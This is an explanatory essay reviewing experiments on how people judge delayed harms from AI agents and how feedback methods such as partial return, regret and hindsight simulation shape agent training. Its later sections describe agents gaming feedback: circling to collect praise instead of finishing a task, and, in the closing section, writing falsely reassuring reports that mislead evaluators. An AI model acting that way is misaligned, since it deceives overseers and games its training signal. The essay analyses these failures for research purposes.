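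Weighing costs against benefits was the main reason given by 39% of people who didn't know the outcome, and by 46% and 38% of those in the two groups who did. These differences were not reliable, so there is no clear sign that uncertainty made people abandon cost-benefit thinking. Knowing the outcome changed the moral judgments of the 274 people who mainly reasoned this way. The other 397 also adjusted their estimates of the odds, but their moral judgments stayed much the same. They may have settled on a rule, such as never threatening to torture anyone, although some named a benefit or a harm as their main reason.

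The decision being judged also made a difference. Among people who didn't know the outcome, those who gave side effects a higher probability judged the corn and a breast cancer screening programme clearly less permissible, with rank correlations of −0.59 and −0.52. For the other four decisions, which included a flu vaccine and threatening a kidnapper, the correlations ranged from −0.16 to 0.08. Each correlation is based on only about 40 people or fewer, so the exact values are unreliable. Fleischhut and colleagues also can't rule out that people chose their estimates to fit a moral judgment they had already made.

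Together with the car experiments, these results suggest that unknown odds matter most when people are already inclined to weigh outcomes and have an accepted default to fall back on. People who follow a rule don't need the odds, and when usable odds are available, people tend to respond to them. Staying in the lane works well as a default because it follows the ordinary rules of driving, keeps the car under better control and doesn't require estimating the bystander's risk.

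An agent that keeps a firm's accounts has no such obvious default. One evaluator might favour plan B because they think the agent should leave working records alone, while another might favour plan A because they think it should fix errors as soon as it finds them, as a good bookkeeper would. If the agent reports only that the mismatch "might cause problems later", evaluators may rely on these assumptions and give little thought to the size of the loss or the six-month delay. A stated 20% risk would help those who are willing to weigh the plans, if they believe the figure.

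## Whether judgments of AI follow the same pattern

Apart from research on self-driving cars, almost all of the evidence so far concerns people, public programmes or money. Research on other kinds of AI has measured how much people worry about its risks, whom they blame when it causes harm, and which of its plans they prefer. A person's answer to one of these questions may not predict their answers to the others. The owner of the small firm might never have worried about bookkeeping software, might have picked plan B in January because it kept the invoices moving, and might still blame the agent when the tax penalty arrives in July. Of the three measures, only the choice between plans closely resembles the feedback used to train an agent. Surveys of worry have much larger samples but provide the least evidence about delay.

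### Worry about present and future risks

In *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (2025), the political scientists Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi report three online experiments with 10,800 people in the United States and Britain. One group read five news headlines, with short introductions, about AI as a threat to humanity's existence. Another read about immediate harms such as discrimination and misinformation, and a third read about AI's benefits. A control group read no headlines. Everyone then rated possible outcomes of AI.

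People were more concerned about immediate risks than existential ones. In the last experiment, 4,800 Americans rated existential harm from AI as less likely than immediate harm, and AI as less capable of causing it. Reading about existential threats raised ratings of AI's ability to cause them by about a quarter of a point on a five-point scale. It did not consistently reduce concern about present harms, although critics of such stories often argue that it does. In the second experiment, people who read existential headlines rated the impact of immediate harms 0.42 points lower on a ten-point scale, but the difference narrowly missed statistical significance after a correction for multiple tests, and there was no such drop in the third experiment.

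The experiments didn't vary when a harm would occur, so they don't show temporal discounting. The University of Zurich's press release about them, *Current AI Risks More Alarming than Apocalyptic Future Scenarios*, contrasts present problems with a catastrophe "far off in the future", but participants rated how likely every outcome was within the same ten years and how significant it would be if it happened. They gave existential harm a lower p and about the same h, which lowers its weight in the formula even if D is 1. Time could still have affected p, since somebody who expects a catastrophe in 2050 should call it unlikely within ten years.

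Surprisingly, people rated the impact of existential catastrophes and everyday harms as about equally significant. A ten-point scale may leave too little room between "serious" and "the end of humanity", or people may give a lower rating to an outcome they find hard to believe, even when told to assume it will happen. Either way, the ratings are a poor measure of h.

Familiarity is a further problem. Suppose somebody worries more about misinformation than about human extinction. Misinformation is already here, close to certain and familiar from the news, all of which would tend to raise worry, but it is also far less severe than extinction, which would tend to reduce it. A single rating can't show how much each factor contributes.

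Even the word "immediate" is imprecise. Hoes and Gilardi count job losses among the immediate risks, although most people who fear losing their job to AI haven't lost it. Job loss dominated the fears in a survey of 51,993 Americans that YouGov ran for the AI company Anthropic in late 2025, according to The Decoder's *Over half of Americans fear losing both their jobs*. People can evidently worry a great deal about a harm that hasn't reached them yet.

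Experts' concern is also hard to interpret. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) asked 272 experts to choose the three areas of AI risk that concerned them most over the next five years. "Overreliance and unsafe use" ranked eighth out of 24 for concern but twentieth for severity, perhaps partly because experts rated severity only within their own specialities. Researchers can at least record how likely a harm is separately from when it might appear, as *From Lived Experience to Insight* (2024), a study of psychological harm from chatbots, does for each risk.

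### Which messages move people

A person can also worry about a risk without wanting to do anything about it. In *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) asked 1,063 Americans which messages about AI would make them most likely to act, for instance by signing a petition. The 18 messages covered six themes, with three messages on each. Each participant saw 15 sets of four and picked the most and least compelling message in each. Messages about jobs and children did best, and those about existential risk did worst.

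The team wants to mobilise the public behind regulation that would also reduce catastrophic risks, and it recommends starting with harms people already care about. This campaigning purpose doesn't make the ranking wrong, and people worried about extinction had little reason to hope for this result. But the team also chose the wording, and three messages are a small sample of the possible messages on a theme.

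Trippenbach and colleagues conclude that diffuse or long-term threats don't easily capture attention. Their results fit this only partly, because messages about inequality and mental health also did badly, and AI can affect both today. The low mental health score was largely due to one unpopular message, about a chatbot that made a good therapist until it made its user doubt reality. Polls that the paper cites also suggest that around 60% of people are concerned about losing control of AI, about the same share as were concerned about its effect on relationships (60%) or jobs (57%) in the team's earlier survey. The questions differed, so the figures aren't strictly comparable. Still, existential risk seems to do much worse as a call to action than as a source of worry.

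### Changing the date

An experiment by Anil Menon and Baobao Zhang comes closer to isolating time. According to UC Merced (2025), where Menon works, the researchers randomly divided 2,440 American adults into four groups. Three groups read that experts expected AI to replace workers in a wide range of jobs by 2026, 2030 or 2060, depending on the group. The fourth group read no date. Participants then estimated when AI would automate their own and other people's jobs, and rated how worried they were about losing work.

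People didn't worry about losing their jobs even when they read that it could happen soon, according to UC Merced's *People Don't Worry About Losing Jobs to AI*, where Menon calls Americans' beliefs about automation "stubborn". If people discounted later harms steeply, the 2026 version of the survey should have alarmed them much more than the 2060 version. Even without discounting, it should have alarmed them more, since many participants will have retired by 2060. The date of a harm may matter little to people, or the participants may not have believed the date they read. The researchers ran the survey in March 2024, when 2026 was less than three years away, and someone who thinks that date is absurd has no reason to worry more after reading it.

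This apparent calm is hard to reconcile with the YouGov survey, in which job loss was the leading fear. But the surveys took place more than a year and a half apart, and a fear can top a list without being very strong.

In *Particip-AI* (2024), Mun, Jiang and colleagues asked 295 Americans about an AI much like today's and a more capable one five to ten years in the future. About 86% thought the present-day system should exist, and 85% thought the future one should. Because the future system also had expert-level knowledge and could connect to other devices, the effects of its date and its abilities could have cancelled each other out.

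Both studies varied when a technology would arrive, not how long its harm would take to appear.

### Blame when a person and an AI both act

Research on blame does describe particular acts by an AI. In *Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment*, María Victoria Carro and David Lagnado (2026) report five experiments with British and American participants. In every story, a person and an AI together cause the hacking of bank accounts, and somebody loses money. Participants rated from 0 to 100 how far the person and the AI had each caused the loss and how much blame each deserved.

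In the second experiment, about 160 people each read one of three versions. In every version, the AI carried out the hacking, so it was closer to the loss than the human was. The versions differed in who had chosen the goal (making money) and the means (hacking the accounts).

| Who made the choices | Human as cause | AI as cause | Blame for human | Blame for AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human chose goal and means | 82 | 62 | 87 | 47 |
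| Human chose goal, AI chose means | 51 | 80 | 50 | 74 |
| AI chose goal and means | 48 | 78 | 49 | 73 |

When the human had chosen both, people saw the human as more of a cause than the AI, even though the human acted longer before the loss. They also thought the human was better able to foresee the loss. In an earlier experiment with two human actors, by contrast, people usually picked the one who carried out the act. Carro and Lagnado suggest that an AI following detailed orders seems less free to refuse than a person would.

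People shifted most of the responsibility to the AI once it chose the means. Letting it choose the goal as well made almost no difference. In the first experiment, which used only the version where the AI chose the means but not the goal, people's explanations focused more on the AI's intentions and rule-breaking than on its being closer to the loss.

In a chain of human actors, who broke a norm can also matter more than who acted later. One aim of the 2014 experiment in *The good, the bad, and the timely* was to separate the effects of time and morality on judgments of cause. According to Carro and Lagnado, it found that acting later made almost no difference to whom people saw as the cause when only the earlier person had broken a norm.

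Carro and Lagnado then swapped the roles, so the AI gave the instructions and a human did the hacking. The human got most of the blame in both versions tested. A person who chose to hack the accounts after an AI asked for money received a causal rating of about 93, compared with 80 for an AI that made the same choice. So people respond to an independent choice in much the same way whether a person or an AI makes it, but they hold the AI somewhat less responsible.

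This suggests that plan B's delay wouldn't protect the agent from blame if it had decided by itself to leave the mismatch alone. If the owner had told it to, the owner would probably take more of the blame. But the bank stories involve deliberate crime, whereas plan B is a gamble with the firm's own money. The stories also varied who made the choices and who acted last, but not whether the loss came a day or a year later.

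The fourth experiment added the developer, whose contribution came earlier still. In one version, the developer had found in testing that the AI could attack banks and released it anyway to beat competitors. In the other, the developer had skipped the tests. People saw the developer as a major cause in both. Adding the developer reduced the user's share of responsibility but hardly changed the AI's.

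That result fits poorly with a common worry about technology. *Moral distance, AI, and the ethics of care*, a conceptual paper, applies to AI the idea that people more easily discount the moral consequences of their acts when those consequences are further in the future. The participants did not seem to excuse developers in this way. Both could be right, since the paper is about people who make decisions and the experiment is about people who judge them. A developer may find next year's harm easy to ignore while the public still holds the developer responsible for it.

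Blame also depends on how many parts a story divides the AI into. In the last experiment, a language model planned the hacking and a separate tool carried it out. When the human had asked only for money, people saw the tool as more of a cause (78) than the language model (69). The human's score was 25, down from 51 when the story described a single AI. An evaluator reading a detailed log of an agent's components might therefore blame the user less than one reading a short summary of the same events.

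### When the designers come into view

People may judge an AI's decision differently when they think about who programmed it. Chen and Xie (2026), in *The Alignment Target Problem*, had 1,002 American adults read about a runaway train carrying four miners. Diverting the train would save the four but kill a miner on another track. In one version a repairman could divert it, and in another an advanced repair robot could. A third version added that the company's engineers had programmed the robot. The fourth gave the same facts but asked about the engineers' decision to program it that way.

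| Whose decision | Diverting is permissible | Should divert |
|---|---|---|
| Repairman | 71.1% | 73.1% |
| Robot | 71.1% | 78.7% |
| Robot, engineers mentioned | 61.8% | 68.3% |
| Engineers who program the robot | 62.9% | 65.3% |

People judged the repairman and the robot about equally, but were less willing to sacrifice the one miner when the scenario included the engineers. Chen and Xie interpret this as a shift from weighing outcomes towards following rules, such as a rule against killing. Rule-based reasoning in people's written explanations also rose, from 17% for the robot to 27% for the engineers. A language model classified the explanations, and the researchers treat this analysis as exploratory. Most people still weighed outcomes in every version.

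The evidence for the effect is weaker than it appears in the table. For permissibility, the drop from the robot to the engineers narrowly missed the usual threshold for statistical significance. When people said what the robot or the engineers should do, their answers did not differ reliably from those for the repairman in either case. Familiarity with AI did not clearly change the effect.

People also became less willing to divert the train when they were judging the robot's decision on the spot and the engineers were only in the background. This makes the result harder to explain by construal level theory, which links distance to thinking about principles and could apply to engineers because they write a program long before an emergency. Chen and Xie offer two other explanations. Programming turns a tragic exception into a standing policy, which people may find harder to accept than a single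 decision. People may also object to letting a machine make such a decision at all.

If the policy explanation is right, it could matter for human feedback. An evaluator who knows that an answer will train an agent is helping to set a policy too, and may rely more on rules than one who thinks they're judging a single case. A strict rule can make the delay irrelevant. For example, an evaluator who thinks a bookkeeper must always correct known errors will choose plan A whether the penalty would come tomorrow or in six months, and no value of D describes that choice.

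Rule-based reasoning may also go along with rejecting AI altogether. In *Why (Not) Use AI?*, Mun, Au Yeong and colleagues (2025) surveyed 197 people about uses such as an AI lawyer or a nutrition adviser, and found more rule-based reasoning among those who thought a use unacceptable. The survey can't show whether the rule or the rejection came first.

The deaths in the train story are immediate, so Chen and Xie's experiment doesn't test delay. It does show why moral ratings and choices need separate questions. Of the 1,002 participants, 89 said both that the train should be diverted and that diverting it was impermissible.

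### Choosing how an AI repairs its own harm

The closest evidence on choice comes from *Human-Guided Harm Recovery for Computer Use Agents* (Li, CH-Wang and colleagues, 2026), which studied what people want an agent to do after it has caused harm, for example by sharing private data or installing malicious software. A language model wrote the scenarios and pairs of possible repair plans. The 230 participants rated each plan from 1 to 5 on eight qualities, imagined that the harm had affected them, and chose the plan they would want the agent to carry out. The study collected 1,130 comparisons.

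The researchers then estimated how much each quality contributed to the choice. The table gives the coefficient for each quality. The third column converts it into the chance of choosing a plan that scores one point higher than the alternative on that quality and the same on the other seven. A chance of 50% means the quality makes no difference.

| Quality | Coefficient | Chance of choosing the higher-scoring plan | p-value |
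|---|---|---|---|
| Speed | 0.258 | 56% | 0.001 |
| Focus on the core problem | 0.249 | 56% | 0.002 |
| Avoiding side harms | 0.089 | 52% | 0.357 |
| Communication | 0.086 | 52% | 0.230 |
| Respect for users' choices | 0.054 | 51% | 0.490 |
| Likelihood of success | −0.023 | 49% | 0.804 |
| Long-term resolution | −0.082 | 48% | 0.237 |
| Comprehensiveness | −0.319 | 42% | 0.002 |

Li and colleagues conclude that people prefer fast, targeted repairs, even at the expense of thoroughness or long-term considerations. The coefficients support the claim about thoroughness, but support for the long-term claim is weaker because that coefficient isn't reliably different from zero. Its standard error implies that the chance of people choosing a long-term fix was between 45% and 51%, so they may have slightly disliked such fixes or not cared about them, but there is no sign that they valued them much.

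Taken literally, though, the analysis implies that people didn't care whether a plan was likely to work, which is hard to believe. The qualities probably overlap, since a plan that addresses every cause of a problem will often prevent it from happening again too. When two qualities rise and fall together, it's hard to tell from a regression which of them people care about.

"Long-term resolution" covers only how well a plan prevents the same harm from recurring and how easy the solution is to maintain. People who prefer a faster plan may not be discounting the future, because a quick repair can reduce the total harm. One participant in a small preliminary study explained a choice by saying that the plan "stops more damage right away". If an agent has posted customers' bank details online, even someone who doesn't discount the future at all would want them taken down today rather than next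 week.

A problem like the bookkeeping one does appear when the harm has stopped. Suppose the mismatch has already caused one customer to pay twice. The agent could spend ten minutes refunding the customer and correcting that invoice, or spend the afternoon reconciling both databases so that nobody else is charged twice. Participants' choices suggest that many evaluators would lean towards the refund. A developer who wants the agent to do both would need to ask about future customers explicitly.

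Li and colleagues sorted the scenarios into ten topics and tested whether each quality carried more weight in some topics than in others. Long-term resolution gained the most weight in scenarios about automatically granting people access to systems, with an effect of 0.26, followed by managing online communities (0.22) and routing city traffic (0.20). In cloud energy management the effect was only 0.05. The access result makes some sense, because a faulty rule will keep letting the wrong people in until somebody changes it. Speed also gained the most weight in traffic routing, so people cared about both urgency and recurrence there.

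These figures come from models that each included only one quality, while the −0.082 in the table comes from a model that held the other seven constant. The figures are therefore not simple corrections to the −0.082 and are most useful for comparing topics with one another.

Participants often disagreed. For 130 of the pairs, two people judged the same plans, and their agreement (Cohen's κ) was only 0.15, where 0 means they agreed no more often than chance and 1 means they always agreed. If two people would choose the same plan half the time by chance, a κ of 0.15 means that participants did so about 58% of the time.

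Li and colleagues treat the disagreement as a real difference in values. Some of it probably is, but the instructions for generating scenarios also encouraged disagreement by asking for harms with no clear best repair, and some participants may have answered carelessly. Having the same people judge the same pairs again a week later would help separate these explanations, because people with stable values should mostly repeat their choices, while careless ones would often switch.

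The participants weren't typical members of the public either. All lived in the United States, had at least an undergraduate degree and said they could program. They may resemble the people developers hire to judge software agents, but the owner of a small firm might care less about a neatly targeted repair and more about whether the problem will come back.

Despite the disagreement, the choices were consistent enough to change what an agent did. Li and colleagues trained a small reward model on the 1,130 comparisons and used it to pick the best of ten repair plans for each task. Another 30 people then watched videos of the results. Based on a model fitted to their judgments, the estimated chance that a viewer would prefer this agent to the one without the reward model was 67%. Viewers were told to choose the faster agent if both had achieved the same result, which built some preference for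 speed into the test. The researchers didn't follow the repaired systems for months, so they couldn't tell whether the preferred repairs lasted.

### The experiment nobody seems to have run

No published experiment appears to vary only the time between an AI's act and the harm it causes. Without one, nobody can say whether people discount delayed harm caused by an AI, or whether they discount it more steeply than delayed harm caused by a person.

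Answering both questions would take four groups of participants. Researchers could reuse the earlier example of the file-deleting timer, with each group reading that either an AI agent or a human assistant set it to go off either tomorrow or in six months. The difference in judgments between the two dates would show how much delay matters for each actor. If that difference is the same for both actors, judgments of AI follow the usual pattern, at least for this kind of harm. The researchers could ask these groups about blame and ask other participants to choose between two plans, since delay may affect blame and choices differently.

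Such an experiment would have to be large. Suppose delay softened judgments of the human assistant by a quarter of a standard deviation, about the effect on distress that Coleman and DeSteno found for a 25-year delay, and softened judgments of the AI by half that. Researchers would need about 2,000 people in each of four groups, or 8,000 in all, to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual significance threshold. A six-month delay would probably have a smaller effect than a 25-year one, and so require even more people.

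## Whether evaluators score an agent's immediate results or its prospects

An evaluator who picks plan B may be discounting the penalty, or may doubt that it will come. They may also think their job is to score only what they see on the screen. A clip of plan B that ends today shows invoices going out as usual and no harm. An agent trained on such clips can learn to avoid the penalty only if evaluators also consider the firm's position at the end of each clip.

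### Three ways to score a clip

The simplest score is the partial return, the sum of the rewards the agent collects within the clip:

partial return = r₁ + r₂ + … + rₙ

A reward is what a moment is worth to the person judging, so a loss is a negative reward. According to *SP3O* (2026), which proposes an alternative, most methods for learning from clips still assume that people choose by partial return, the sum of the rewards within each clip.

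The other two scores take account of what comes later. Let V(start) be the total reward to expect from the beginning of the clip onwards if the agent makes the best available decisions, and V(end) the total to expect from the end of the clip onwards. Then

change in expected return = partial return + V(end) − V(start)

Regret measures how far the agent's decisions fall short of the best ones:

regret = the sum, over the decisions in the clip, of V(before the decision) − Q(decision)

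Here Q is the total reward expected if the agent makes that decision and then the best possible ones. A clip with only the best decisions has a regret of 0, and any worse decision raises it. Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2022), in *Models of human preference for learning reward functions*, proposed regret as a better account of how people choose.

We can apply the three scores to clips of the firm's agent that end today. We assume that the choice of plan is final, and that the evaluator accepts the 20% risk and doesn't discount. V(end) is 0 after plan A and −600 after plan B. Both clips start from the same position, so V(start) doesn't affect the comparison and we can set it to 0.

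| Score | Plan A | Plan B | Preferred plan |
|---|---|---|---|
| Partial return | −400 | 0 | B |
| Change in expected return | −400 | −600 | A |
| Regret (lower is better) | 0 | 200 | A |

(The true V(start) is −400, because the best plan costs the firm $400. With that figure the changes in expected return are 0 and −200, and the gap is still $200.)

Regret and change in expected return differ once luck has affected the outcome. If the clips ran for six months instead, plan B's change in expected return would be 0 without a penalty and −3,000 with one. Its regret would be 200 in both cases, because regret depends on the odds when the agent made the decision.

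Partial return is equivalent to setting D to 1 until the clip ends and 0 afterwards. If evaluators score clips this way, their horizon is wherever the developer happened to end the recording, however much they care about later outcomes.

Knox and colleagues illustrate the problem with two clips of a speeding car. In the first, the car is heading for a brick wall when the clip ends. In the second, it escapes a crash with only a scrape. The first clip has the higher partial return because it ends before any damage occurs. Plan B is much like the first clip.

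Longer clips wouldn't fully solve this. Knox and colleagues proved that rankings based on partial return can be insufficient to determine whether a gamble is worth taking. Partial return ranks the six-month clips in this order: plan B without a penalty, plan A, then plan B with a penalty. The order would be the same if the penalty were only $1,000, even though plan B would then be the better plan, with an expected loss of $200. Rankings based on regret would change, with plan A moving from first place to last. The proof assumes that people never make mistakes. In practice, they make more mistakes when two clips are close in value, so how often they err gives some information about the size of the gap.

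### A delivery game

To find out which score people use, Knox and colleagues taught online workers a game in which a van makes deliveries on a grid of streets. Reaching the destination earned $50, hitting a sheep cost $50, and either ended the game. Each move cost $1 on ordinary road and $2 on brick. Squares could also hold a coin worth $1 or a roadblock that cost $1. These dollars were only part of the game, and every worker was paid a flat $5.

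Participants drove the van on several practice maps. They then compared 40–50 pairs of clips, typically three moves long, from a 10-by-10 map. The researchers designed the game so that bad moves were easy to spot but the best ones were hard to find.

The researchers excluded 58 of the 143 people for scoring too low on a quiz about the rules. They excluded another 35 for preferring a clip in which the van hit a sheep to one in which it didn't, which they took as a sign of confusion or inattention. That left 50 people and 1,812 choices.

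The researchers then measured how well each rule predicted the choices. The loss in the table is the average of −ln(p), where p is the probability the rule assigned to the choice a person actually made, so a lower loss is better. The last column converts each loss back into a typical probability.

| Rule | Loss | Typical probability given to the actual choice |
|---|---|---|
| Coin toss | 0.693 | 50% |
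| Partial return | 0.620 | 54% |
| Regret | 0.573 | 56% |
| Mixture with fitted weights | 0.548 | 58% |

Regret predicted people's choices better than partial return did, but neither predicted them very well. The effect of every move in this game was certain, so regret and change in expected return always favoured the same clip, and the experiment couldn't distinguish between the two measures.

The mixture is more informative because it has separate weights for the reward within the clip, the prospects at its end and the prospects at its start. With the first weight scaled to 1, the second was 0.94 and the third −0.53. So people cared almost as much about where the van ended up as about what it had earned on the way, and they only partly allowed for a good or bad starting position. If people weighed plan B's prospects at 0.94, its $600 expected loss would count as $564, and they would choose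 plan A.

That weight can't be read as a D close to 1, because "after the clip" in this game meant the van's next few moves, and no participant had to think about a loss six months away.

The choice of clips may also have widened the gap between the rules, because Knox and colleagues deliberately included many pairs on which partial return and regret disagree. This is a sensible way to compare the two rules, but it doesn't show how often they would disagree about an agent's ordinary work.

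The choice of rule also affected the trained agent, mainly when data were scarce. The researchers split the choices into batches and used each batch to train a van. Both rules always led to near-perfect driving with about 180 choices or more, but regret did so more often than partial return with about 90 or fewer. Partial return did this well only after the researchers added extra pairs of clips chosen to help it. Without them, the van trained under partial return drove worse than one that moved at random.

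### Trying to change what people report

If a training method assumes people follow one rule but they follow another, a developer can change the method or try to change the rule people follow. Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues (2025) tried the second approach in *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF*, using the same delivery game. They wanted to change how people turned the game's rewards into choices without changing the rewards.

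They tested three methods, each against a control group:

- Displayed information: the screen showed each clip's partial return or its regret.
- Training: participants learned to calculate one of the two scores, practised with feedback, and then used it to choose. In a follow-up, they learned the rule in the delivery game and then judged clips from a new game about a spaceship.
- Question wording: the control group answered "Which path do you prefer?" Other groups were asked which path "has better immediate outcomes" or which "reflects better decision-making".

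The table shows the percentage of choices that matched the rule the researchers were promoting.

| Method | People per group | Partial return: control | Partial return: promoted | Regret: control | Regret: promoted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Displayed information | 39–43 | 48.6% | 75.3% | 55.9% | 75.8% |
| Training, same game | 10 | 53.7% | 75.5% | 68.8% | 75.4% |
| Training, new game | 10 | 60.0% | 86.3% | 72.9% | 72.6% |
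| Question wording | 9 | 54.8% | 65.2% | 69.9% | 68.7% |

Every method made people rely more on immediate results. Displayed information and training in the same game also made them rely more on prospects, but this effect of training didn't carry over to the new game, and the question about decision-making didn't reliably change how much they relied on prospects.

One reason is that people already leaned towards prospects. In the last three control groups, regret matched 69–73% of choices and partial return only 54–60%, so regret had less room to improve. (The first control group judged pairs selected in a different way.) People also agreed more with the rule based on prospects. After training in the delivery game, those who had learned it rated their agreement at 6.3 on average, from 1 (always disagreed) to 7 (always agreed), while those who had learned partial return rated that rule 4.2.

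Judging prospects also takes more effort. In the experiment with the new game, people who had learned to calculate regret found it harder to focus than those who had learned partial return, and rated themselves worse at the calculation. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues suspect that learning a difficult rule and then a second game tired the regret group out. They suggest teaching people to judge prospects by intuition instead, which the control groups were already doing to some extent.

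The samples were very small in all but the first experiment. The statistical tests compared hundreds of individual choices, but these came from only nine or ten people per group. One person with an unusual approach could affect 50 choices, so the results are less certain than the tests suggest. The researchers also excluded 19 of 49 people from the training experiment and 33 of 60 from the wording experiment for misunderstanding the game or not paying attention.

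Another experiment made the game more like plan B by adding chance. The van could enter a tunnel and come out of another at random, so a good decision could turn out badly. Asking about decision-making lowered agreement with regret from 65.9% to 61.2%. A question meant to promote change in expected return, "Which path do you prefer to start with?", raised agreement with that rule from 67.8% to 69.4%. Neither change was statistically reliable.

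Given the wording result, asking evaluators of the bookkeeping agent "Which plan had the better outcome?" could easily push them towards plan B, because the clip shows only today's outcome. Asking which plan shows better judgment seems safer, but these experiments give little reason to expect it to make evaluators more far-sighted than a neutral question would.

Displaying information had a large effect on both rules, but it's the hardest method to use in practice. To show evaluators that plan B has a regret of $200, a developer would already have to know the size and probability of the penalty, and could then train the agent on that information directly.

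### Mistaking prospects for reward

If evaluators judge by prospects and prefer plan A, a developer whose method assumes partial return will misread their choices. Plan A's clip shows a $400 loss and the other clip shows none, so the method can fit their preference only by assigning plan A's clip the higher reward.

Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2023), in *Learning Optimal Advantage from Preferences and Mistaking It for Reward*, showed that the reward model in this case learns an approximation of the optimal advantage, which is the negative of regret for each decision. In the firm's case, plan A has an advantage of 0 and plan B an advantage of −200. An agent that mistakes these figures for what the firm loses on the day will still choose plan A.

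If the scores are exact, mistaking advantage for reward counts the penalty only once, when the agent chooses plan B in January. By July, nothing the agent can do will remove the penalty, so the best action available that day has an advantage of 0. Knox and colleagues proved more generally that treating advantage as reward leaves the best behaviour unchanged if the best action in every situation scores exactly 0.

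Learned scores are rarely exact. Choices show only the difference between two scores, so when the clips are the same length, adding the same amount to every score fits the choices just as well. If the best action each hour scores +1 instead of 0, the agent can raise its total by never finishing the job. If that action scores −1, the agent does better by finishing as early as possible, perhaps before it has checked the accounts.

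Knox and colleagues tested this in 1,080 training runs on small grid games, using simulated choices based on regret. They compared an agent that took the highest-scoring action at each step with one that treated the scores as rewards to add up over time. The two performed differently in only 75 runs. In 73 of those, the researchers could predict which agent would do better from two facts: whether finishing the game was the best way to play, and whether going round in a circle could earn a positive total under the learned scores. Adding clips that continue after the task is over, where every step is worth 0, moved the best scores closer to 0 but didn't fully remove the problem.

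Researchers had earlier faced a similar problem with agents that learn from a person's praise and criticism as they act. The designer of such an agent has to decide how far ahead it should look. A common method is exponential discounting, which multiplies a reward t steps away by γ^t, where γ ranges from 0 to 1. When γ is 0, the agent considers only the feedback on its next action, and when γ is 1, it values all future feedback equally. Knox and Stone, in *Learning Non-Myopically from Human-Generated Reward*, call an agent myopic if it heavily discounts future reward.

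Knox and Stone (2012), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Reward*, found that agents had to discount future reward heavily in tasks that end when the agent reaches a goal. People tend to give more praise than criticism, so a far-sighted agent can earn more by avoiding the goal. If a trainer gives one point of praise for each step and the goal is five steps away, going straight there earns five points, while wandering in circles earns points for as long as the trainer keeps watching. Knox and Stone call this the "positive circuits" problem.

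Knox and Stone (2014) later found that they could reduce this problem by making the task continue after the agent reached the goal, so that finishing no longer cut off the praise. With this change, they built what they describe as the first agent to learn successfully from a human trainer's reward without being myopic. But in further studies in the same article, *Framing reinforcement learning from human reward*, the trainers' generous praise caused problems again when the agent updated its estimates mostly for situations close to its current one.

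A myopic agent can still behave well over the long run if its trainer looks ahead. If the trainer praises the bookkeeping agent for fixing the mismatch because they foresee the penalty, the agent doesn't need to foresee it. Knox and colleagues made a related argument about chatbots in 2023. Developers typically train a chatbot as if each reply were a complete task, which amounts to setting γ to 0. Since a conversation can go on for many turns, this is hard to justify unless evaluators judge each reply by how the conversation is likely to go from there, rather than by its immediate reward alone. But even then, the chatbot won't learn to account for consequences the evaluators miss.

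Scores based on prospects can also become outdated. *Choice Between Partial Trajectories* (2024) models a person's choice between clips as based on the reward within each clip plus a value for its final position, which approximates the reward still to come. That value depends on both the person's goals and their beliefs about what will happen. Suppose the firm hires a bookkeeper who checks the databases every week, and the risk of a penalty falls from 20% to 5%. Plan B's expected loss falls to $150, making it the better plan. A developer who knew how bad evaluators considered a $3,000 loss could reevaluate the plans with the new odds, but an agent that had learned only that fixing mismatches scores higher would keep freezing the invoices.

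### Consequences the evaluator cannot see

The delivery game shows that people can judge an agent by its prospects, but the conditions were unusually favourable. Participants had learned all the rules, could see the whole map, and had passed a quiz. If a clip ended with the van next to a sheep, the danger was visible on the screen.

A clip of plan B doesn't show that the database feeds the tax return. An evaluator who doesn't know this, or doesn't think of it, will set V(end) at 0 and score plan B at 0 + 0 = 0, the same as its partial return. They will choose plan B even if they are trying hard to judge the firm's prospects.

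Researchers disagree about how much an evaluator needs to know. The regret model assumes that people can recognise the best available decisions, though Knox and colleagues acknowledge that this will be less true where people have less expertise. *SP3O* assumes only that people understand how the agent they're watching is likely to continue, which they can learn from the clips.

The two assumptions can lead to different scores. Suppose the agent could still reconcile the records tomorrow for the same $400. Under the best possible continuation, plan B would then cost no more than plan A, so the two would tie. But an evaluator who has watched this agent repeatedly ignore mismatches, and expects it to ignore this one too, would still put plan B's prospects at −$600. This second approach seems closer to how a sensible employer would judge an employee. Watching more clips would help the evaluator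 predict what the agent will do, but if every clip ends on the same day, the evaluator would learn nothing from them about the tax return.

Researchers could test how much this matters by changing what participants in the delivery game know. One group would see the whole map, and another would see only the squares the van crosses during the clip. A third would see the whole map but wouldn't learn that sheep are dangerous. If the second and third groups' choices followed partial return much more closely than the first group's, the far-sighted judgments in the original experiment would have depended on information that evaluators of a long-running agent often lack.

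## Whether to collect feedback after the consequences are known

An evaluator who doesn't know that the database feeds the tax return can't foresee a penalty, but can recognise one when it arrives. A developer could wait until July, show the evaluator what happened, and ask for a judgment then. That would be slow, and few firms would agree to risk real penalties to produce training data. In *RLHS*, Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025) propose simulating the consequences instead, a method they call reinforcement learning from hindsight simulation.

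They worry more that the AI can influence what evaluators expect than that evaluators know too little. An AI trained on those expectations may learn to raise people's hopes instead of improving their results.

### A prediction the AI can influence

Liang and colleagues define a person's utility as the total reward they receive after the interaction ends, with later rewards discounted. Nobody knows this total when the interaction ends, but there are two ways to estimate it:

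- Foresight value is the utility the person expects, given what they believe after the interaction.
- Hindsight value is the utility to expect according to the AI's world model, meaning its model of how events are likely to unfold.

Suppose the bookkeeping agent chooses plan B and writes a report for the evaluator. If the evaluator correctly believes the risk is 20%, plan B's foresight value is −$600. If the agent describes the mismatch as routine and the evaluator therefore believes the risk is 5%, the foresight value is −$150, which is better than plan A's −$400. The report has raised the foresight value by $450 without helping the firm. The hindsight value stays at −$600 whatever the report contains.

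Training can produce deception even if nobody intends it. The agent tries many reports, the reassuring ones score higher, and training makes them more common. This is an example of Goodhart's law, which holds that a measure becomes less reliable once people or machines optimise for it.

The argument holds even if the world model is inaccurate. If the modeled risk of a penalty is 10%, plan B's hindsight value is −$300 and the agent learns the wrong plan, but it still gains nothing by misleading the evaluator.

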